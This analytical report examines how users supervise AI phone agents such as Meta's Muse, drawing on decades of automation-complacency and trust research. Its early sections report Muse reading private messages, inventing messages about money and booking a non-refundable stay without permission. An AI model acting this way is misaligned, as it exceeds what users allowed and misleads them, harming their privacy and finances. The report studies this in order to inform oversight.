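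That is good evidence about the database, but there are other ways to read a message. In November, Reuters worked with staff of the encrypted messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce Muse's access to Signal chats. On a Mac, Muse reached them through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). Meta says a Mac user has to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this again in the settings. So even if Aten is right that he never granted Full Disk Access, Muse could have seen a message on his screen under some other permission. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Reece thought it would be very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

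If it did happen that way, the problem resembles Robb's. A person who allows screen recording so that an agent can work on a spreadsheet also lets it see whatever else appears on the screen. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for Mac software. It cited agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", but did not name any agent.

### The posts from Meta's employees

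The largest collection of complaints came from inside Meta. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (18 November 2026) drew on internal posts, more than two dozen by Constantin's count. Employees described Muse reading private messages, making up purchases, and sending them chats that seemed meant for other people.

One employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, and wrote that she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague found that his Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but notifications display their text, so an agent with notification access can read them without breaking the encryption. Meta's spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.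 Both accounts could be true if the default applied only to the employees' version.

Another employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it mentioned two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. Someone else got a message about a coffee table, which they said was "not my conversation". The employees worried that Muse was mixing up accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said instead that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response, often about money or safety.

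The reports conflict on how firmly Meta established this. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", meaning the AI model made them up. Constantin writes that Reuters could not establish whether Muse was inventing data or showing people someone else's. An employee without such an account at Capital One can tell that the balance is not theirs, but not whether it belongs to a real customer. Only Meta can check that, by comparing the message with what Muse had access to.

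The post most relevant to oversight may be a short one in which an employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the claim is true, the failure was severe by any ordinary standard, and asking the user before buying should prevent it. Asking first is less practical for reading, because an agent may look at hundreds of notifications in a day and nobody would approve them one by one. The practical protection there is to limit what the agent can see.

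Meta called these isolated incidents and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations. Two dozen posts can't show otherwise, because nobody outside Meta knows how many employees were testing Muse or how many tasks it had done for them. But even if something like the Airbnb booking happened to only one user in 10,000, it would affect 1,000 of 10 million users.

On 24 November, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading an investigation by several states into whether Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. The investigation might obtain records that show whether the balances were leaked or invented.

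### Ten million downloads

Some individuals used Muse less after the publicity. Robb disconnected it from most of his apps, though he said he would consider turning it back on, and he went on to test a competing agent, Grok Bot. One person who shared his story on X called it "dangerous and creepy" and reported deleting Muse. Sood wrote that arranging an in-person pickup was well beyond what they would hand to an agent, which leaves room for delegating other kinds of tasks.

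The published totals are not enough to answer the question for other users. On 21 October, 43 days after the launch, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 18 November, 71 days after the launch, Reuters put downloads at more than 10 million. Because one figure counts accounts and the other downloads, and each is only a minimum, the difference between them does not measure growth over those four weeks.

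Both figures also date from after Robb's story, which was in the news by 28 September, so neither provides a baseline from before the publicity. Both are cumulative and still include downloads by people who later deleted the app, so they would keep rising even if half the users left, as long as some new ones arrived. Muse's advertising, which reached New York subway stations in October, could easily have brought in more people than the bad news drove away.

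Even an accurate count of active users would leave out most of what matters for reliance, because it would treat someone who asks Muse about the weather every morning the same as someone who lets it negotiate with strangers. Researchers would need to know how many people withdrew an "always allow" permission after 28 September, and whether they withdrew it for Marketplace alone or for everything, to tell whether Robb's experience changed what people delegate. They would also need the share of Muse's requests that users refuse, and especially the share of harmful requests, to tell how well users check it.

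Amazon blocks Muse from shopping on its site, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents into customers' accounts to act for them, according to Ma. A user who stops buying through Muse may have lost confidence in it or run into one of these blocks, and the adoption figures would look the same either way. Robb, a Toronto user who has disconnected Muse from most of his apps, presumably still counts among the 10 million, so the figures would hardly reflect his change of mind.

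## Watching automation that seldom fails: simulators and cars

No one has published the share of a phone agent's harmful actions that its owner stops. Psychologists have measured the equivalent share for other machines since the early 1990s, mainly by planting failures in flight simulators and counting how many the person at the controls catches. Simulated cockpits are not phones, but the job resembles the one Google and Meta give their users, who leave the work to the machine, do something else, and step in when it goes wrong.

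### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in detail for 24 people, apparently those in the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments.

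Each person had three tasks, in separate windows on one screen. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the second, they switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level. In the third, the computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers moved constantly.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the right key before the program reset the gauge. A computer that had missed a fault therefore looked much like one with no fault to report, just as a phone agent's false report of completion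 looks like a true one.

The researchers varied how many faults the computer missed.

| Group | Missed by the computer, per 10 minutes | Missed in the first 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 of 16 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 of 16 | 70 |
| Varying reliability | 7 and 2 in turn | 45 |

In the last 20 minutes of the final session the automation stopped working altogether, which left the person with all the faults.

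People first practised all three tasks by hand. The researchers then told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, because the computer would watch the gauges. The researchers also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. Google gives Gemini's users a similar pair of instructions.

The constant and varying groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the varying group caught more of the computer's failures in every later block. Its catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The averages were 82% for varying reliability and 33% for constant, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. When the automation stopped working, the constant group improved but still did not reach the varying group's level.

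### Why steady reliability made people worse

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Someone whose monitor misses two faults in every block soon settles on how much attention it needs, while someone whose monitor is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten has reason to keep checking it.

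The number of failures each group faced probably doesn't explain the gap between 33% and 82%. The constant group with low reliability faced 70 failures, against 45 for the varying group, yet its detection rate did not differ significantly from that of the constant group that faced only 20. With so few people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two constant groups, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as that gap.

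The varying group was more vigilant but did no worse at the other tasks, the joystick and the fuel, so people in the constant group could probably have looked at the gauges more often without flying any worse.

Still, the effect depended on having those other tasks. In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. Being busy wasn't enough to cause the problem either, since both groups had detected most faults during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. People did badly when they were busy and also had automation with constant reliability that was supposed to detect faults for them. Someone who does other things while an agent shops for them is usually in the same situation.

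### Rarer failures

Even at the "high" reliability level in this experiment, the computer missed one fault in eight, which would be poor for a commercial product. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Among people who also had to do the flying tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

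Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised reliability to realistic levels in two studies where people monitored several displays during a simulated flight task. The studies also tested whether people caught a single failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse when the displays took more thought to interpret. This matters for phones because an agent's proposed reply to a buyer takes more thought to check than a number beside a carton of milk.

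Trust rose with reliability in these studies, and monitoring fell as trust rose. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored less well overall. This conflicts with the flight experiment that Lee and See cite, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more failures.

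In a hospital simulation reported in *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to a system's alerts about simulated heart tracings. In the condition with only one wrong alert, no participant rejected it.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises research that found the opposite problem, underreliance, with machines that offer a diagnosis, such as a weather forecast or the likely course of a disease. As these aids become more reliable, people depend on them more, but by less than the improvement warrants. They would get more cases right if they overruled the machine less. These results seem to differ from the cockpit results because the jobs differ. A person who receives a diagnosis has an opinion to compare it with and must decide each case, while a person watching gauges decides nothing unless they happen to look. A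 phone owner could well make both mistakes, rewriting a good email draft but missing a changed delivery address.

### Rare targets in visual search

An owner who reads a checkout page is searching a picture for something wrong. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people miss more targets in such searches when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

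Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely reasons people miss rare targets. People who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. Both habits lead to fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Phone users with these habits would refuse fewer good orders and approve more bad ones.

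The largest data set comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Using about 200 million trials, Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs found that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, with an adjusted R² of 0.92. Each tenfold drop in frequency therefore lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

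These players had plenty of practice at finding forbidden things but still missed the kinds they hardly ever saw. A phone owner who often corrects wrong quantities could also stay bad at noticing a wrong address.

The figures also suggest that a somewhat safer agent might bring no benefit. If a severe failure occurs in 10 of every 1,000 errands and the owner catches 92% of them, 0.8 get through. If the maker then reduces failures to 1.5 per 1,000, and the owner, who now rarely sees one, catches only 27%, about 1.1 get through. Further improvement does help, because at 0.1 failures per 1,000, only 0.1 get through even if the owner catches none. Nobody has measured whether phone owners follow the same curve, and a game player has less to lose than someone paying for groceries.

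Some of these misses may be hasty responses that people would correct if they could. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people who seldom see targets respond faster and miss more, but miss fewer when they can correct a response. A short delay during which the owner could take back an approval might help for the same reason, but it would not help an owner who never noticed the wrong address.

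Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It gave them bursts of trials with many targets and told them whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. An agent's maker could copy this by planting fake errors for the owner to find, though few people would want their shopping assistant to test them.

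### Three explanations

One explanation is limited attention. Somebody can't look at four gauges while steering a target with a joystick, and people who had only the gauges to watch performed almost perfectly, which supports this explanation. Attention can also drift when no other task competes for it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. But limited attention alone can't explain why constant reliability did so much harm in the 1993 experiment, because the group with varying reliability had the same tasks and did equally well on the ones other than monitoring.

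A lowered expectation of failure explains that difference better. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Lowered expectations could also explain the stricter standard of evidence in visual search. They don't readily explain why people with no other task caught failures so well when reliability was constant, unless those people kept watching because they had nothing else to do.

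The third explanation is that people sensibly save effort by looking less when looking rarely turns up a failure. This follows the checking rule, in which the value of a check falls as p falls. The explanation fits the general decline in monitoring as machines improve, but it fits the 1993 data less well. People weighing effort against benefit should have checked far more often with 70 failures to find than with 20, yet the two constant groups performed about the same. The explanation fits better if it also counts what people learn about the machine's reliability. When reliability changes, each look also shows whether the machine has become worse, so the varying group had more to gain from looking.

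The three can operate together. After many uneventful checks, a busy person will expect the least trouble from the automation, and so will save effort by watching it less.

### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. Anyone watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss what happens elsewhere. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

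Each failure in the 1993 experiment lasted ten seconds. If a person glances at the gauges every T seconds and recognises any fault at once, the share they catch is 10/T, up to 100%. A glance every 12 seconds catches about 83% of faults, and a glance every 30 seconds catches 33%. Whether every 30 seconds is too seldom depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a drifting target or a low fuel tank, and the instructions gave no weight to any of them. As the aviation safety site SKYbrary points out, a critic has to show that the person looked less often than was optimal, and the optimum is very hard to define.

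*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to define complacency. The model assigns penalties to ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest penalty, which was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the checking rule, under which fewer failures justify fewer checks, so the result presumably depends on how heavily the model penalizes each check and each missed failure. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse.

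One reply to Moray is that the groups can be compared without knowing the optimum. Both groups did the same three tasks under the same instructions, and the varying group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the rest of its work. The constant group could therefore have caught more failures without doing worse on its other work, unless looking at gauges is tiring in a way that the scores didn't reflect.

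Another reply is to build a task in which the optimal checking is known. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis and could count how many of them the person opened. People often accepted a diagnosis without opening them all. This is direct evidence of incomplete checking, but whether a complete check was worth the effort depends on the stakes.

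Moray's objection is strongest against blaming individuals. The owner of a phone agent doesn't know p, so nobody can say they should have checked the live view every 30 seconds instead of every minute, and missing a bad tap is poor evidence of negligence. But if owners who watch sensibly catch a third of severe failures, the other two-thirds still do harm, and a maker who relies on owners to stop them has planned badly.

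### Drivers and their reminders

Driver assistance gives ordinary consumers the same supervisory job. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist steer within a lane and keep a distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system makes a mistake. Because people use these systems for months on their own errands, their behavior shows how drivers supervise automation after the novelty wears off.

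The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance. The sample is small, but Bailey and Scerbo also found in the simulator that monitoring declined with experience.

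Carmakers try to prevent this with attention reminders. In September 2024 the Institute published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every 3.1 miles. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. For about half the warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the car to detect.

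If the driver didn't respond, the warnings became more insistent. Warnings escalated this way less than half as often after the first week, so drivers had improved by the car's own measure. But camera footage showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers looked away from the road or did other things more often around the time of a warning, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after it stopped.

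Drivers had learned to silence the reminders by nudging the wheel. A driver who can do that within seconds is at least awake and within reach of the controls, which has some value. But the nudge doesn't require looking at the road, and a driver who has learned to give it quickly may get more uninterrupted time with a phone. These drivers responded to the reminders faster than before but paid less attention, whereas repetition can also weaken the response itself, as it does with web browser warnings.

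A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better measure of attention, but it can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. That limitation matters because Dewis and colleagues attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, was harsher about Autopilot, concluding that Tesla had paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that gave them a lot of latitude. Its investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In more than half of the frontal crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

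Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update that added warnings and controls. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in April 2024. After further crashes involving updated cars, it opened another that month into whether the update had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

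These crashes show that some drivers failed to pay attention even when their own lives depended on it. High stakes alone are evidently not enough to keep people attentive, so there is little reason to expect the risk of losing $300 to do so. The crashes don't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because nobody reports inattentive driving that ends safely.

### What a phone errand has in common with these tasks

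| | Flight simulator | Driver assistance | Phone errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other things to do | Joystick and fuel tanks | Phone, food, passengers | Anything the owner likes |
| Time to notice a failure | 10 seconds | Often a few seconds | About two seconds for a tap, unlimited at checkout |
| What prompts a look | Nothing, if the monitor fails | Periodic reminders | A notification or confirmation prompt, if the agent sends one |
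| Loss from a missed failure | None | Injury or death | Usually small, occasionally severe |

Watching a phone agent live has most of the features that made people miss failures in the simulator. A wrong tap passes in moments, the agent is usually right, and the owner has something else to do. An owner who has gone to another room is worse placed than the simulator participants, who had the gauges on the same screen as their other tasks.

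Reviewing a checkout page is more like screening an X-ray of a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes classic vigilance tasks, where the signal soon disappears, from screening tasks, where the image stays until the person moves on. Screening is easier in one respect, because the page doesn't change while the phone's owner is looking elsewhere. People still miss rare targets, even with unlimited time, because they stop looking too soon. But unlike an airport screener, the owner knows what should be there. Someone who asked for three cartons of milk can check the page for that number.

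These experiments include nothing like the standing permission Robb gave Muse. The person monitoring the gauges could always look at them and press a key, and a driver can always brake, but Robb didn't know there was a sale to watch.

Phone agents may also be less consistent than the constant-reliability automation in the 1993 study. An agent that works well in one shop's app and makes mistakes in another's gives its owner some of the variation that kept the variable-reliability group alert. That could make owners more watchful, at least in the apps where they have seen trouble. It would probably help them less in catching severe failures, because most of the variation they see is in small mistakes.

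Cockpit designers can also keep operators involved by handing the task back to them from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. A phone owner could do the same by placing every tenth grocery order by hand, which would take a few minutes a month. Nobody has tested whether that would help them notice a wrong address on the other nine.

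## How a run of successes and a single failure change reliance

A user has to decide whether to give the agent a task, and then how closely to check it. They base the first decision mainly on how earlier tasks went, and in the first few months usually none of those tasks has failed severely. When one does, the user has to judge how much to change their reliance on the agent.

### What a clean record can show

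If errands are independent and equally risky, an agent with a severe failure rate of p gets through n errands without a severe failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 0.998ⁿ for an agent that fails severely in 2 of 1,000 errands, and 0.98ⁿ for one that fails ten times as often.

| Errands so far | Chance of a clean record, better agent (0.2%) | Chance of a clean record, worse agent (2%) | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean record (95% confidence) |
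|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 55% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 5% | practically 0 | 0.2% |

After a month of daily errands, the worse agent is still more likely than not to have a clean record. A hundred clean errands are better evidence, since the better agent is about six times as likely as the worse one to produce that record. But a hundred clean errands hardly help a user tell the better agent from one that is ten times safer, since the better agent would have a clean record 82% of the time and the safer one 98%.

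The last column uses the rule of three, which says that if nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To bring the bound down to 2 in 1,000, an owner needs 1,500 errands without a failure. At one errand a day, that takes about four years, and the maker will probably have replaced the AI model several times by then.

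Errands differ in risk, so a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an agent fails severely in 1 of 5,000 grocery orders but in 1 of 100 sales to strangers. An owner who has delegated 95 grocery orders and 5 sales has a 93% chance of a clean record, even though each sale is 50 times as likely to fail severely. Taken alone, the five clean sales are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. A record can also look clean because nobody told the owner about something the agent disclosed.

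### Learning the odds from experience

People don't seem to allow for how little a short record can show. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students in Haifa choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half learned them by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

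In one choice, people could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. It was chosen by 36% of the 25 people who read those odds and 72% of the 25 who learned about the options by pressing buttons. A phone owner deciding whether to keep reading checkout pages also chooses between a small certain loss and a rare large one, and learns about the risk from experience, much as the second group did.

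Part of the explanation is that people stopped sampling early. They typically pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an event that has a 10% chance of occurring on each press. All 12 people who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. People also gave more weight to what they had seen last. Across all the problems, the second half of a person's samples predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few samples, so giving those samples more weight reduces its influence even on people who have seen it.

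Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the underweighting of rare events comes from sampling error, since people who happen not to see a rare event judge sensibly from what they did see. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If sampling error is the whole problem, makers should be able to largely solve it by publishing a measured failure rate, but this will help less if a run of good experiences also makes people discount a rate they know.

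The owner of a phone agent is even less likely than those students to learn about rare failures from a small sample, because the rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5%, more than ten times the 0.2% in the example. Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission but gives no rate, and the students who read about rare events tended to give them too much weight. An owner could plausibly be too cautious in the first week, when the warning is fresh, and too relaxed three months later.

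### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment that tracked trust before and after a machine failed. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40 a pump did not respond accurately.

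Trust rose slightly while the plant worked and fell sharply after each fault. The effects then lasted for several trials, as Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports from the thesis behind this work. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. In simplified form,

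trust now = a × (trust before) + b × (output) − c × (fault).

If a is less than 1, the loss of trust from a fault fades. With an invented value of 0.7, a fall of four points shrinks to 2.8 after one good trial and to about one after four. In this model, trust recovers because good trials follow, whether or not anyone has repaired the pump.

In Lee's experiments, people's use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A model combining the two accounted for between 61% and 86.5% of the variation in use. Later work found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than themselves and take over when they don't. So after the same failure, an owner who finds shopping apps easy would probably stop using a phone agent sooner than one who can barely read the screen. The second owner may keep relying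 on an agent they no longer trust because they have no better option.

Operators also watched automation more often when they distrusted it. After a failure, an owner might therefore catch a larger share of the agent's errors until trust recovers and they watch less again.

### How far trust should fall

Yang and colleagues measured the fall and recovery of trust in finer detail. In their experiment, 75 people studied a set of pictures and then took 40 tests, choosing which of two pictures they had seen. For each one, they answered alone, saw a computer's suggestion, answered again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer's suggestions were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

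A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on how the person had answered, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, about three times as much. Much of this imbalance, which researchers often call a negativity bias, is good sense. Someone trying to tell whether an aid is right 90% or 70% of the time should give a failure about four times the weight of a success, because a 70% aid fails three times as often as a 90% one, while the 90% aid succeeds only 1.3 times as often.

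When severe failures are rare, one failure should count for much more than one success. If an owner thinks their agent is equally likely to have a severe failure rate of 0.2% or 2% per errand, 99 clean errands should make them 86% confident that it has the lower rate. A severe failure on the hundredth should reduce that to 38%, because one failure offsets about 127 clean errands.

Users are therefore right to trust the agent much less after a failure, though one failure doesn't prove that the agent is bad. Unless the maker has fixed the cause, ten successful errands are far too few to restore that trust. Offsetting the failure takes 127 successful errands, or about four months at one errand a day.

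By the end of the picture tests, average trust in the three groups was 57, 74 and 82, rising with the reliability of the aid. People can tell better machines from worse ones when failures are common enough. These participants saw between 4 and 12 failures in 40 tests, whereas a phone owner whose agent has run 40 errands has probably seen no severe failure.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

People may also abandon a machine that still performs better than they do. In the largest of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 1,036 people recruited online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using a few facts about each state, such as its population rank. A statistical model did the same task using the same facts.

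Some participants first made ten practice forecasts with feedback, some watched the model make ten, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the study's data, gives the counts behind these percentages.

| What people saw before choosing | People | Chose the model |
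|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own results | 261 | 60% |
| The model's results | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants' by 8.3, so choosing the model would have earned participants 49 cents instead of 30. Yet seeing the model's results reduced the share who chose it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people less willing to rely on their own forecasts. The other three studies that varied what people saw had the same overall result, including one where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

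Inflated expectations probably contributed. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for only 6. Advertising that shows only flawless errands could set phone agent users up for the same disappointment.

The effect has limits. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large study partly because some earlier, similar experiments had produced weaker results. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappeared when feedback showed that the AI's errors were smaller. Of those who had seen the model err, 43% still bet on it, so only a minority of the people who would otherwise have used the model abandoned it.

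These participants also saw a series of slightly wrong forecasts, unlike a user whose agent causes one disaster after a hundred perfect errands. Their experience was closer to using an agent that often picks the wrong tortillas. A user might give up on that agent over errors that cost a few cents, even if they make as many mistakes themselves. Whether giving up is a mistake depends on how the agent's errors compare with the user's own. Most people occasionally order the wrong groceries, but few unknowingly arrange for a stranger to visit.

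### Following a robot that got lost

A robot experiment had the opposite result. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door everyone had come in through.

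The conference paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot, including 13 who had just watched it get lost. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just performed badly. But the sample is small, and by the same calculation as for clean errands, the result for those 13 is compatible with a population in which about a fifth would refuse to follow such a robot.

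The researchers put people off the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists possible explanations, which include that they knew they were in no real danger or thought the experiment required them to follow it.

Three of the same researchers ran a version of the experiment on a computer and got very different results. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), people recruited online steered through a virtual office and had 30 seconds to escape in an emergency. The robot was followed by 71% of people if it had earlier led them straight to the meeting room, but by only 24% if it had taken a detour through another room.

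The researchers suggest that the robot in the real corridor became an authority figure under time pressure. The online participants also had a countdown, but no smoke around them or robot in front of them. After the same kind of failure, most people online rejected the robot, while nobody in the corridor did. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how owners will respond when a phone agent fails. An owner at home with a familiar app to fall back on may find it easier to refuse an agent's help than one who is late for a train.

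### Does severity matter?

None of these experiments included a severe failure. Failures of the pump and the picture aid harmed nobody, and a bad forecast cost a participant less than a dollar. To separate the effect of severity from that of frequency, an experimenter would have to keep the failure rate constant and vary only the loss, for example by taking either $1 or $30 from participants' earnings. The experimenter could then record which tasks participants delegated next.

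Yang and colleagues' data allow part of that comparison. When a person's first answer was right and the computer suggested a wrong one, trust fell by 3.7 points if the person kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched. The same error therefore reduced trust less when it did no harm.

A phone owner who catches a near miss, such as a wrong delivery address at checkout, is likely to lose less trust in the agent than one whose groceries go to the wrong house. But both errors are equally strong evidence against the agent. Owners would learn much more about rare failures, and with less harm, if they gave near misses as much weight as disasters.

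Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), found that any sign of incompetence in a simulated plant's automation reduced trust, even when the incompetence didn't affect the plant's performance. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat this study, from 2021, and records it as failed. That attempt concerned how trust develops rather than how it falls and recovers after a fault, but it is still a reason for some caution about the original findings.

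Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied severity more directly in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. They had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times, either by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or missing a piece and carrying on as if holding it. The severity of both the current failure and the previous one affected trust. Trust fell less when the robot repeated a failure than when it failed in a different way each time. But even the worst of these failures only left a puzzle piece in the wrong place, so the study can't show how people respond to losing $300.

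In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to judge descriptions of AI agents' failures. The study was not specific to phone agents, and many of the failure categories came from online forums about coding tools. Users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. Fewer participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure.

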